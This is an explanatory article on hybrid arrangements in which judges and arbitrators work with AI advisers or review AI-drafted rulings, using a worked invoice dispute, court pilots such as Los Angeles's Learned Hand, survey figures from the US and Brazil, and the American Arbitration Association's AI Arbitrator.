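# Courts and professions in which humans and AI advise or check one another before full automation

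## What are these arrangements, and why do courts want them?

A hybrid arrangement is a decision process in which a human and an artificial intelligence (AI) system each contribute to the same decision or caseload. Courts, arbitration bodies and hospitals now run or test such arrangements, which vary considerably. In a court, the AI may summarise a dispute for the judge, draft the ruling that the judge signs, or decide the case separately so that someone can compare its decision with the judge's. Hybrid arrangements stop short of full automation, in which an AI makes the binding decision and no human routinely reviews it.

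### One motion in three courts

In an ordinary dispute, a food supplier sues a restaurant owner over $40,000 in unpaid invoices. The owner files a motion, which is a request for a ruling from the judge, arguing that the supplier sued three months after the four-year limit expired. The supplier answers with a two-year-old email in which the owner promised to "sort out what we owe". In many places a written acknowledgment of a debt restarts the four years, so the judge has to decide whether this email counts as one. The papers run to about 200 pages with the exhibits, and the ruling may end the case.

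Now suppose that three courts receive these papers.

One court uses an AI adviser, meaning an AI that gives a human its analysis, recommendation or draft before the human decides. The software produces a memo with a timeline, each side's arguments, the leading cases and perhaps a recommendation to grant the motion. The judge reads the memo, looks at as much of the file as she thinks necessary, decides and writes the ruling. If she departs from the recommendation, her decision is called an override.

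Another court uses AI-first decisions. The AI issues a complete preliminary ruling, with reasons and citations, that dismisses the supplier's suit. The judge reviews the text, changes whatever she thinks is wrong and signs it, which gives it the same force as any other ruling.

In the remaining court, the judge and the AI each produce a ruling from the same file, without access to the other's. The court needs a rule for cases in which the two rulings differ. It might send the file to a second judge, or let the human ruling stand and record the difference for later study.

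Four choices separate the three designs.

| | Who decides first | Who sees whose answer | Who has the last word | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | The judge, with the AI's advice in hand | The judge sees the AI's analysis | The judge | The judge overrides the advice |
| AI-first decision | The AI | The judge sees a full ruling | The judge, by signing | The judge edits or replaces the draft |
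| Independent decisions | Neither; they work in parallel | Neither sees the other's answer | Whoever the court's rule names | The rule applies, for instance a second judge decides |

Real practice does not always fit one row. Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses AI. Before a hearing, he has a tool build a timeline of the case, and he may ask it for questions to put to the lawyers. It sometimes drafts the ruling too, but only after he has decided and only in areas of law he knows well. The signed ruling would look the same if a judge had asked for the draft before opening the file.

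The order matters because of two habits of mind. Anchoring is the tendency to let the first answer a person sees influence their own judgment. A judge whose memo opens with "three months too late" may weigh the email against that conclusion instead of starting from the email. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led the person to reject it. A judge shows this bias if she signs a draft ruling that omits the email, even though the email is on page 170 of the file. Either habit can lead to rubber-stamping, which means approving decisions without examining them enough to notice errors. Independent decisions protect the judge from both habits but save none of her time, because she has to do the whole job herself.

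Lawmakers and court administrators often ask for a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take part in or approve each decision. All three courts meet this requirement. It helps determine who has the final say, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has read page 170.

### Advice and review among humans

Judges have long had help deciding cases. A law clerk is a lawyer, often a recent graduate, who researches and drafts for one judge. A staff attorney does similar work for a whole court. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) recounts that the US Supreme Court justice Horace Gray hired the first clerk and paid him out of his own pocket, and that over the following decades clerks went from taking dictation to researching to drafting. Ehrlich, who argues appeals in California, sees AI as a plausible next step.

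Ehrlich's best example is a state appeal court in Riverside, California, which sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal, a month or two before they argue the case. He has heard the justices discuss "what the tentative says" as though its author were not in the room, probably because a research attorney wrote most of it. A court could do the same with an AI draft and ask the lawyers what the analysis got wrong. This would be an AI-first decision, with the valuable addition that the parties would also see the draft, so the supplier's lawyer would notice a missing email at once.

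The federal trial courts have a more formal version. A magistrate judge, a judicial officer whom the district judges appoint for a fixed term, can write a report and recommendation on a motion. The parties then have 14 days to object. The district judge decides any part under objection "de novo", with no duty to defer to the recommendation, and may adopt, change or reject it. The judge usually reviews the other parts less closely. This leaves much of the work of finding errors to the losing side, which has a strong incentive to do it but must be able to afford a lawyer or know how to object.

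An appeal is a request to a higher court to correct a ruling. Appeal judges in the United States also review questions of law de novo, but they generally accept the trial judge's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong. Whether the owner really sent the email is a question of fact, so a mistake there is hard to undo later. Arbitration offers even less review. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties agree to use in place of a court, and judges can set aside an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds such as corruption. AI may well reach the deciding seat there first. The law professor Eric Posner raised that prospect in an April 2026 lecture, citing an AI-driven platform from the American Arbitration Association, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

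These human arrangements don't guarantee that the person with the last word actually makes the decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judging, cites a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni of judges who set bail, the terms on which a defendant stays free until trial. The judges claimed to weigh many factors, but in practice they appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. The study is old and covers one kind of quick criminal hearing, but it is a reason not to compare AI-assisted judges with an imaginary judge whom nobody influences.

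### What the software does with a case file

The AI in these arrangements is usually a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Court software gives the model an instruction, such as "summarise each side's arguments", along with the case file, or passages picked out by a search if the file is too long. The model generates its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the file, the instruction and the text produced so far. Ehrlich thinks current models can quickly produce a competent tentative ruling from the papers on a motion.

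They also make two kinds of mistakes. First, they invent citations. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) includes a judge's account of a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Legal publishers reduce this problem by connecting their tools to databases of real cases, and a clerk who looks up every citation will catch the remaining fakes. Second, they write summaries that misstate a case or leave out the email. Nobody can catch an omission without going back to the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

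### The pressure of cases

Courts accept these risks because many of them cannot keep up with their caseloads. Portugal had 605,550 pending cases in 2025, 4.1% more than a year earlier, and 1,939 judges, or roughly 310 cases per judge, according to ECO's *Como estão a mudar os juízes e os tribunais em Portugal?* (2026). Brazil's courts received a record 40.9 million new cases in 2025 and ended the year with 75.5 million pending. Those figures come from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, as reported in a legal-software company's press release that Estado de Minas ran as *Brasil registra 40,9 milhões de novos processos* (2026). The CNJ counted about 18,400 judges for its 2024 survey, which makes roughly 4,100 pending cases per judge. The two countries may well count cases differently, so the comparison is rough, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

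Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a Brazilian judge, moved from a domestic violence court to a civil court in São Paulo in 2025. He told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he made the move only because he was willing to use AI. He called the volume absurd and the work hugely repetitive. He also said he constantly reminds his staff to check everything.

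In the United States the clearest change is in suits by people without lawyers, whom American courts call pro se litigants. Drafting a federal complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, used to be hard enough to keep most of them out. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those of prisoners, and found that the self-represented share stayed near 11% for two decades and then climbed to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The growth came in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a complaint is mostly a well-organised account of events, and hardly at all in patent or securities fraud cases. These suits also generate more work, with filings and orders in their first 180 days 158% above the pre-AI average by mid-2025. Courts cannot add life-tenured judges to handle them, because only Congress can create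 those judgeships.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, and every method of detecting AI-written text has problems. Their detector flagged 1% of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such tools wrongly flag people who write English as a second language and miss AI text that has been paraphrased. The first objection is much weaker here, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period. If the second is right, the true share for early 2026 is higher than 18%.

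Stanford researchers had a worse problem when a single detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. They then calibrated their tools against filings in which judges had already caught invented citations. Using this more careful method, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* estimates that more than a third of the complaints show signs of AI drafting.

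State courts handle most American litigation, and the evidence there is thinner. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports, using figures from the National Center for State Courts, that new civil cases rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the center, said administrators do not know whether AI is responsible, but she found it suggestive that contract cases were climbing while injury and property cases were not. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) covers a Stanford conference where panelists spoke of judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings and of three in four litigants appearing without a lawyer. Such caseloads probably help explain why the Los Angeles trial court is piloting an AI tool for its judges. But Ehrlich points out that a judge too busy to draft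 a ruling is unlikely to have time to verify one.

### How many judges use AI

The best American figures come from Jaitley and colleagues, including Judge Rodriguez. In December 2025 they sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 answered. More than 60% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. On a later question about what they used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using a listed tool, three of them every week. Some may not think of an AI feature inside a legal research service as AI, which would also explain why headline figures vary so much with the wording of the question.

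The federal judges surveyed used AI most often for legal research (30%). Only 1.8% used it to draft case documents such as orders and opinions, 4.5% used it to inform decisions, and 1.8% used it to make them. These answers suggest that federal judges are mostly at the AI-adviser end of the range, and that they use AI lightly even there. But the sample is small, and judges who rely heavily on AI have good reason not to reply. A San Diego County judge said at the Stanford conference that when someone surveyed 135 judges in the county, only 10 to 12% responded, and most of them did not want to discuss the subject.

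In Brazil, by contrast, Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reports a CNJ survey of 1,041 judges in which 84% use AI at work. Of those users, 67.3% draft case documents with it, which is more than half of all the judges who answered. Among users, 97.1% say they always review the output, and 62.1% never disclose that they used AI. The review figure is self-reported, and a survey cannot check whether the judges do review the output.

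Motta gives the comparable share for 2024 as 13.3%. Folha de Pernambuco's *Uso de inteligência artificial no Judiciário ainda é pouco frequente* reports that 49% of the judges who replied to the earlier survey had tried generative AI and 27% of that group had used it professionally, which implies about the same share. The CNJ used no sampling method that year and heard from 9.1% of the country's judges, but a rise from roughly one in eight to more than four in five is too large to be explained by who answered. The courts have also been building their own tools. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) lists 157 AI projects in 43 courts, 92 of them in regular use. Of the 157, 82 are generative, and their main purpose is drafting orders and judgments.

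Two other figures deserve less weight. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) gives 44% for 2023, but that figure covers "judicial operators", a wider group than judges. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that every participating judge used generative AI, but that is because the National Center for State Courts had picked early adopters.

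### A settlement or a stage

People who accept all of these numbers still disagree about where they lead. Posner and Ehrlich each describe an arrangement that could last. Posner does not expect AI to replace judges soon. He thinks judges will more likely rely on it behind the scenes, often without saying so, and he would keep a person in charge of the close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Ehrlich would divide the work by type of case. He thinks AI is well suited to the large majority of cases, which depend on settled rules, while people should keep those that depend on a clash of values, along with the power to reject a result that is legally correct but plainly unjust.

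Others regard the human role as temporary. Floudas argues in *Judement is Turned Backwards and Justice Standeth Afar Off* that no stable balance with a person in the loop can survive the pressure of backlogs and budgets. Ehrlich concedes part of this. He says that the quality of AI legal work drops sharply without a skilled human directing it, but that each new generation of models shifts the balance. They disagree about what the judge in the supplier's case will still contribute once the drafts she reviews seldom need correcting and several hundred more are waiting.

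## What happens when an AI advises the judge before the ruling?

A judge with an AI adviser still makes the ruling herself. How much the advice influences her depends on what the software gives her, when she reads it, and how much of the file she reads on her own. The best-documented example is Learned Hand, a tool named after an American judge that Los Angeles is piloting. Shlomo Klapper, a former federal appeals court clerk who also worked for the surveillance company Palantir, founded the business in 2024. According to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), the tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

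### From case file to draft ruling

A judge or research attorney first uploads the papers. The tool then organises the record and prepares material suited to the type of motion, according to Learned Hand's March 2026 announcement with the Los Angeles court. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* gives examples of the motions, including requests for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. The restaurant owner's motion could easily be one of those.

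The AI's output can take several forms, and some leave the judge much more to do than others. A summary sets out each side's arguments and leaves the result open. A research memo adds the leading cases and applies them to the facts, which usually points towards an answer even if the memo doesn't state one. A recommendation states the answer. A draft tentative ruling goes furthest, because it is written as the judge's own decision. In California, a tentative ruling is a provisional decision that the judge shares with the parties so they can argue against it at the hearing. Learned Hand can draft in a judge's style by imitating samples of earlier writing.

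The company has built in protections against invented cases. When it announced its contract with the Michigan Supreme Court, Learned Hand (2025) described the tool as "a closed universe" of verified legal authorities and court guidance. The output links to its sources, and a process called Deep Verify checks every sentence of a draft order against the cases it cites. These checks should catch most fake citations, and they let a judge quickly check a sentence she doubts. But they can't detect that a draft has left out evidence, such as the email on page 170.

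The Los Angeles court requires judges to review and edit a draft before they adopt it as a tentative ruling. This requirement is odd because a judge can meet it by changing a few words, while a judge who has read the whole file and found nothing wrong has no reason to change anything. Requiring judges to open the exhibits would serve the purpose of review better, but it would be much harder to enforce.

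The parties may never learn that AI advised the judge. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when generative AI wrote the entire document. Los Angeles judges must also edit what the AI writes, so one who follows the rules may never have anything to disclose. David Slayton, the Los Angeles court's chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times that under state rules judges must consider disclosing their use of AI, but that nothing requires them to disclose it. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether the people suing know that the tool is being tested on their cases.

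Disclosing that software wrote the draft probably matters less to the supplier than it would to a party without a lawyer, or in a case where the first thing anyone sees is the final order. Her lawyer will see the tentative ruling whoever wrote it, and he can point to the missing email at the hearing. With disclosure, he would also know to look for omissions in particular.

### Los Angeles, Riverside and Michigan

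Los Angeles has the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year. Its contract with Learned Hand is worth roughly $314,000 and runs into early 2027. Six civil judges and their research attorneys have access, and Slayton says they mainly use the tool to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. Riverside's agreement is worth $10,000. Seven attorneys who work on civil and probate (wills and estates) cases use the tool there, mostly for research memos. Jason Galkin, who runs the court, says nobody uses it to draft tentative rulings.

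It isn't clear how much of the Los Angeles work involves live cases. Slayton's account sounds as if judges are using the tool in their daily work. But a court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing uses motions judges have already decided, and that the court was "several months, if not years" away from implementing such a tool. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the six judges are drafting tentative rulings for motions that have already been decided. The contract allows testing on live cases.

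Testing the tool on old motions lets the court compare its analysis with rulings that judges reached without it. Michigan's staff similarly checked the tool's output against their court's own work from past cases before the court signed its contract in August 2025. This kind of test can show whether the software's analysis matches the court's, but not whether reading the draft first changes a judge's ruling, because no judge rules during the test. Some of the old rulings may also be in the underlying models' training data, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

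Michigan's Supreme Court now uses the tool to review applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases. Top courts turn down most such applications, usually in a sentence or two. A bad summary at this stage could therefore end a case without any written reasons for a lawyer to criticise.

The Los Angeles contract includes a roadmap for testing the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. The criminal tests would cover motions to suppress, which decide whether the prosecution can use a piece of evidence, and requests for relief after a conviction. Slayton says the tool will stay in the civil division until the court's leadership is comfortable. The court evaluates it every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and neutral writing, but officials would not describe in detail how they will decide when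 it is safe to expand. Riverside has set no criteria for expansion because it is still finding out whether the tool helps its staff.

In emails about the Riverside pilot that CalMatters obtained, Klapper proposed to start with one common civil motion and then "expand quickly once we earn our stripes", and he asked for a list of the work that caused the most pain. A court executive named disputes over attorney fees and over discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. For criminal cases, the court suggested the matters with the most paper, such as death penalty petitions and parole revocations. Choosing matters with the most paper makes sense for saving time, but those are also the matters where an omission from a summary is hardest to spot, and an omission would be especially serious in a death penalty petition.

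The most heated argument is about California's Racial Justice Act, a 2020 law that lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on the ground of racial bias. At a luncheon for judges in March 2026, two judges who lead the criminal branch said the tool could one day help with these petitions. One judge who attended understood them to mean that it could write tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or let it proceed. Klapper and Slayton denied having any such plan, and a spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said it had not begun. People file these petitions from prison, and the court appoints a lawyer only for those that appear to have merit. An AI draft would therefore reach the judge before the prisoner had a lawyer to find its mistakes, leaving the prisoner in a much weaker position than the supplier.

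Learned Hand says it tests its tool for accuracy and bias. It had published no results by May 2026, and neither the company nor the California courts appear to have published any since. Meanwhile, the legal software company Clio has announced its acquisition of Learned Hand. Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* describes the deal as Clio's first move into the judiciary. Arnold (2026), in *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*, reported on September 17 that Clio had chosen the head of the American Arbitration Association, a former chief justice of Michigan, as its general manager for the judiciary.

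Courts can choose to publish their results. The Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project* (2026) summarises a trial in which judges put questions to AI assistants that could not browse the web and could draw only on approved sources. The court surveyed the judges before, during and after the trial, recorded how much they used the assistants, and scored the answers to 90 test questions it had written. The judges also met every week to compare experiences and learn about the risks. The court's longer *AI Pilot Project Report* (2026) gives the scores for each assistant. The trial was small, with 17 judges in the two-month survey, and none of these methods could show whether an answer changed a ruling. But another court can see what Québec measured and repeat it, which is not yet possible with Los Angeles.

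### England and Brazil

England has so far only announced its plans. On June 9, 2026 the Ministry of Justice said it would develop AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. The assistants would help with research and case analysis after testing in "highly controlled environments", according to the UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*. A separate tool would help judges schedule trials by finding the cases that are ready and grouping similar hearings. Officials described the assistants as digital paralegals that would summarise documents and look up precedents but play no part in judicial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) noted on June 10 that the technology did not yet exist.

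The promise about decisions is harder to keep than it sounds, because a summary that leaves out a reason for leniency could lengthen a sentence even if the software recommended nothing. Sentencing is one of the judge's main decisions in the Crown Court, along with evidence and procedure, since juries decide guilt. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that the English judiciary's position since October is that AI must not determine outcomes and that judges must verify every output. The Ministry of Justice's *Tech boost to keep UK legal sector at the cutting edge* (2026) reported on November 19 that findings were a few weeks away from the government's AI Growth Labs, where legal technology firms can test products. Those findings may include little about tools for judges.

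Brazil, where most of the judges in the CNJ's survey already use AI, is much further along. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) attributes this to fully digital records, strong central direction and one of the highest rates of litigation in the world. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who served on the CNJ group formed to regulate generative AI in the courts. Brazilian courts also build their own generative tools, while American courts have adopted fewer systems designed for courts. A 2025 CNJ resolution sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and requires extra safeguards for others.

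Drafting tools suit this kind of caseload because it is so repetitive. Ferrari and colleagues write that judges spend hours on long files that differ in only a few details, then produce almost identical judgments. A template draft may well be right for 99 of these files and wrong for the one with an unusual email in it. The judge still has to find the details that differ, and reviewing a run of correct drafts is poor practice for that.

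### Does it matter who writes the first draft?

Nathan Hochman, the district attorney of Los Angeles County, is happy for software to take over the repetitive parts of summary judgment motions but objects to software that drafts the ruling. He told the Los Angeles Times that a draft arriving "before the judge has taken their own position" greatly influences the position the judge ends up taking. A judge outside the pilot, speaking anonymously, described the same anchoring effect. Even if you reject the AI's draft, the judge said, "psychologically that has become your reference point".

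Rob Oftring, the court's chief spokesman, replied that none of this is new, since research attorneys and clerks have long helped judges with summaries, analysis and drafting without taking over the decision. The history supports him. In *Chief Justice Robots*, an essay about AI judges, the law professor Volokh (2019) describes staff attorneys who write memos that judges receive before they have read the briefs. In the federal appeals court for the western states, staff attorneys present simple cases to a panel of judges along with a draft decision. In *Beyond chatbots*, the California trial judge Schwartz (2026) points out that judges don't usually tell the parties how they work with their clerks.

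Hochman had already allowed for this, however. His warning was explicitly about drafts by judicial assistants and law clerks, so it applies to the old practice as much as to the new one. If clerks' drafts have always steered judges, the long history shows that courts have put up with the problem, not how big it is. Experiments can measure the size of the problem, but the Los Angeles pilot, as far as the court has described it, isn't designed to.

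Some things change when software replaces the clerk. A judge can ask a clerk what she left out, and over a year learns where that clerk tends to go wrong. Clerks also make different mistakes in different judges' offices, while a flaw in a shared tool can push every judge who uses it the same way. That is a minor concern with six judges but would be a serious one with 600. But software is easier to test than a person. Klapper concedes that his tool may be biased, but he argues that its advantage over humans is that people can test it for bias. His argument would be much stronger if the tests were public.

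The comparison also assumes that the judge has a clerk. Schwartz has about 930 civil cases and shares one research attorney with two other assignments. She estimates that a federal judge has roughly 350 cases and several clerks. Without an AI draft, judges in her position often have no draft at all and read the motion in a hurry. Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI*, a column that defends the use of such tools, says the present system forces trial judges to choose between doing the job well and doing it at all.

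Schwartz asks courts to publicly debate using AI for this work. She doesn't conclude that they should adopt it, but she suggests conditions, several of which go well beyond what Los Angeles has announced. Courts would publish what their tools can do and the limits they place on them. They would use only tools validated for the specific judicial task, and would confine those tools to the record and the relevant law. They would also keep measuring the results, including what happens on appeal and whether some groups of litigants do worse.

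### Weakening the pull of the draft

One way to keep the AI's advice but reduce its influence is to have the judge form a view first. She reads the briefs and records a provisional ruling in a line or two, such as "deny, because the email acknowledges the debt", before opening the AI's memo. If the memo changes her mind, she has to find a stronger argument than the one she wrote down. The court can also count how often the memo changed the result and check later which view the appeal court preferred.

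The drawback of a judge-first rule is that the judge gets no help with the reading, which takes much of the time. Klapper recalls that some of his cases waited almost a year because he didn't have five free hours to read the papers, and he would still need those hours under this rule. As a compromise, a court could ask the judge for a provisional view on the briefs alone and leave the exhibits to the software. This would work in the supplier's case as long as her lawyer's brief quoted the email. A judge can also become anchored to a first view, and after writing "deny" may resist a good argument for "grant" in the memo.

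Some judges already choose to form a view before they see an AI draft. Rodriguez, the Texas federal judge, lets AI draft only after he has decided. Sir Colin Birss, who now leads the English judiciary's work on AI, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. He explained that he was about to do the task himself and "knew the answer". The simplest AI staff attorney in Volokh's essay works the same way. The judge states the result and the main reasons, the software writes the opinion, and the judge edits it. If the opinion doesn't satisfy her, she can ask for one that reaches the opposite result. But neither California court has announced a rule that judges must form a view before they see a draft, and no court appears to require judges to record one.

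Volokh also describes a more advanced staff attorney that proposes the result. In his first sketch, the software writes an opinion for each possible outcome, and the judge reads them all and adopts the one that persuades her. For the restaurant owner's motion, it would write one opinion dismissing the suit as three months late and another letting it continue. The opinion for the supplier would have almost no basis except the email, so the software would have to search for the email to write it. Forcing that search is probably the design's biggest advantage, since an ordinary summary doesn't require it.

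If an AI drafts an opinion for each possible result, the judge has at least twice as much to read, and the number of opinions grows quickly with the number of claims. If a motion attacks three claims, and each can survive or fail, there are eight possible results. Writing a short argument for and against each claim would take six pieces instead of eight full opinions and would be easier to follow.

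The more persuasive opinion may not be the better one. Volokh uses persuasion as his test because lawyers often disagree about which result is correct, but any reader can say which opinion convinced her. He expects experienced judges to see through improper appeals to emotion, but a language model's bias may be harder to notice. If its training text contains many more rulings that dismiss late suits than rulings that allow them, it may write better dismissals, and the judge would have no way to tell whether a dismissal was more persuasive for that reason or because the law supported it.

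In Volokh's next step, the software still writes the most persuasive opinion it can for every plausible result, but it then scores how persuasive each one is and gives the judge only the winner. This brings back the problem that the separate opinions had solved, because the judge again sees a single draft. She can't tell whether the runner-up scored 20 or 79 against the winner's 80. The software already has the scores, so it could show them to her. It could also show her the runner-up whenever the gap is small, which would limit the extra reading to close cases.

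Volokh's essay is a thought experiment from 2019, and no court is known to have tried drafting an opinion for each possible result. The Los Angeles court could test this cheaply with the old motions it says it is already using. It could give some judges one draft and others two, in cases new to all of them, and count how often each group reached the result the software ranked first.

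## What happens when the AI decides first and a human signs?

When an AI decides first, the human starts from a finished answer and has to check it for errors. The most developed example comes from private arbitration. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit, launched the AI Arbitrator, software that drafts an award (an arbitrator's final decision) for a human arbitrator to review and sign.

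The association began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can settle from documents alone. Bridget McCormack, its president at the time, said in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that it chose these cases because it had a good library of past ones to build on and wasn't ready to have software evaluate live witnesses, though the system accepts written testimony. The association planned from the start to add other industries and larger claims, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). By December 2026, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page offered the service for commercial cases too.

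The food supplier's $40,000 claim over unpaid invoices would now fit, because it has two parties, written evidence and a demand for money. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes*, as of July 2026 the software handled only money claims and could not produce a binding award in California. In May, National Law Review reported a $25,000 limit, which would exclude her claim. The rules contain no such limit, so it may have applied only to the early phase.

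### From consent to a signed award

The supplier files her claim online under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026). The current version took effect on February 18, 2026 and replaced one from 2025. She describes the dispute, states the amount and uploads the arbitration clause in her contract. She pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.

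The restaurant owner then has ten business days to agree. If he refuses, the supplier gets her money back, and the association moves the case to its ordinary arbitration process if the contract calls for one. If he accepts, the AI makes a preliminary decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues as the award. The two sides can also agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

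The supplier then has ten business days to send her arguments, evidence and legal authorities, the owner has ten to answer, and she has ten to reply. A counterclaim adds another round. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator will consider anything outside these submissions, so the supplier must include the email in which the owner promised to "sort out what we owe".

McCormack described the software as about 20 agents, AI programs that each handle part of the work. Some list the claims, work out what each side must prove and match the evidence to it. The parties then receive the summaries and can correct them. If the summary lists the invoices but omits the email, the supplier can point this out before the case is decided. This is probably the best safeguard in the process, because the parties already know what is in the file.

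But the parties check only the AI's summary of the case and never see its analysis of the main issues or its draft award. Suppose the summary mentions the email correctly, but the AI then concludes that "sort out what we owe" is too vague to acknowledge a debt. The supplier will first learn of this from the signed award, when she can no longer cite a ruling that treated similar words as enough. She then has ten business days to ask the arbitrator to fix clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision itself.

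Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) nevertheless suggests that the process may be more transparent than typical arbitration at the association. The claim has some merit, because parties in an ordinary arbitration don't see the arbitrator's draft either, and they rarely get to correct her understanding of the case before she rules. But an ordinary arbitrator has worked through the file to reach her conclusion, while here the human may know the case mainly from the software's account.

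### The human arbitrator's week

The software also chooses the human arbitrator from the association's national roster. A September critique in Mondaq (2026) objects that the selection criteria are secret, even though the freedom to choose an arbitrator is one of the main things commercial parties value in arbitration. If a party objects to the choice on grounds such as bias, the association will replace the arbitrator.

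The software first summarizes the main issues, and the arbitrator can edit the summary. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis. Finally, it drafts an award, and she can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

Asking for feedback on each issue is better than asking for one signature at the end, because it is harder to approve ten separate analyses without reading any. The software requires this feedback before the arbitrator moves on to the amounts, although until July 2026 a bug sometimes let arbitrators skip it. The weakness is anchoring, because the arbitrator sees the AI's view of each issue before stating her own. It would be easy to add a judge-first rule that requires her to give a one-line answer to each issue before the analysis appears.

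She also has little time, because the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. Without extensions or a counterclaim, the three rounds of papers can take six weeks, but the human review has to fit into one. The rules don't specify how the association and the arbitrator split the $2,500. If $1,500 went to an arbitrator who charges $400 an hour, it would pay for less than four hours. That might be enough to read 200 pages and look up the main authorities, but it would leave little time to investigate any doubts.

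The Scottish law firm Brodies takes a more favourable view in *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026). It argues that the human arbitrator is in a comparable position to a traditional decision-maker because she can review all the material the AI had, along with the corrected summaries. She can read all of it, but that doesn't settle how much she will read. The association gives these arbitrators special training in reviewing AI analyses. As of March, however, it had published no firm guidance on how deeply they must examine the submissions and the draft, according to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*. One losing party has challenged an award, alleging that the arbitrator handed the decision to AI, but the court dismissed the case without addressing that claim.

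The association's list of known faults shows why the underlying papers matter. In July it warned that the page of case highlights could wrongly indicate that the claimant had submitted no position statement, and that the case summary or the analysis of key issues sometimes failed to appear. It invited users who saw these faults to get in touch so that it could confirm the arbitrator had everything. An arbitrator who relies on the highlights page might think the supplier had not argued her case, but would notice the mistake at once on opening the submissions.

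### Training, savings and actual use

The association built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), they trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. McCormack added that the agents ultimately work from a handbook. Old awards are good for teaching software how arbitrators reason and write, but they are weaker evidence of the right answer, because courts almost never correct an arbitrator's mistakes and the mistaken awards stay in the collection.

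McCormack said in February 2026 that John Choi, a law professor, had tested the system against human arbitrators with "excellent" results. The association had not yet released the results. Results on construction cases would also be little evidence of how well the system handles a dispute over food invoices.

The American Arbitration Association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster than before. Its product page attributes figures like these to "early results from the AI Arbitrator". But its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same numbers on October 13, 2025, three weeks before the launch, and credited them to early testing. They are best read as the association's own projections, since no real case could have produced them by then.

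The system has had few real cases. McCormack counted one in February 2026, and Quinn Emanuel wrote that the software had not issued an award as of March. No public report of an award appears to have followed. The July release notes mention fixes to final awards that showed the wrong party names, but those errors could easily have come up in testing. Arbitration is confidential, so an award may exist without outsiders knowing. Still, the association promotes the tool heavily and would probably have announced the first one.

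The need for consent explains much of the delay. Contracts written before the launch don't mention an AI arbitrator, so both sides usually have to agree to one after they have fallen out. Whoever owes the money may well prefer a slower process. McCormack thinks the tool suits disputes between hospitals and insurers, but she acknowledged that some people in those disputes like to hold on to their money. The restaurant owner, by contrast, might welcome a quick end to the claim because he thinks it is too late.

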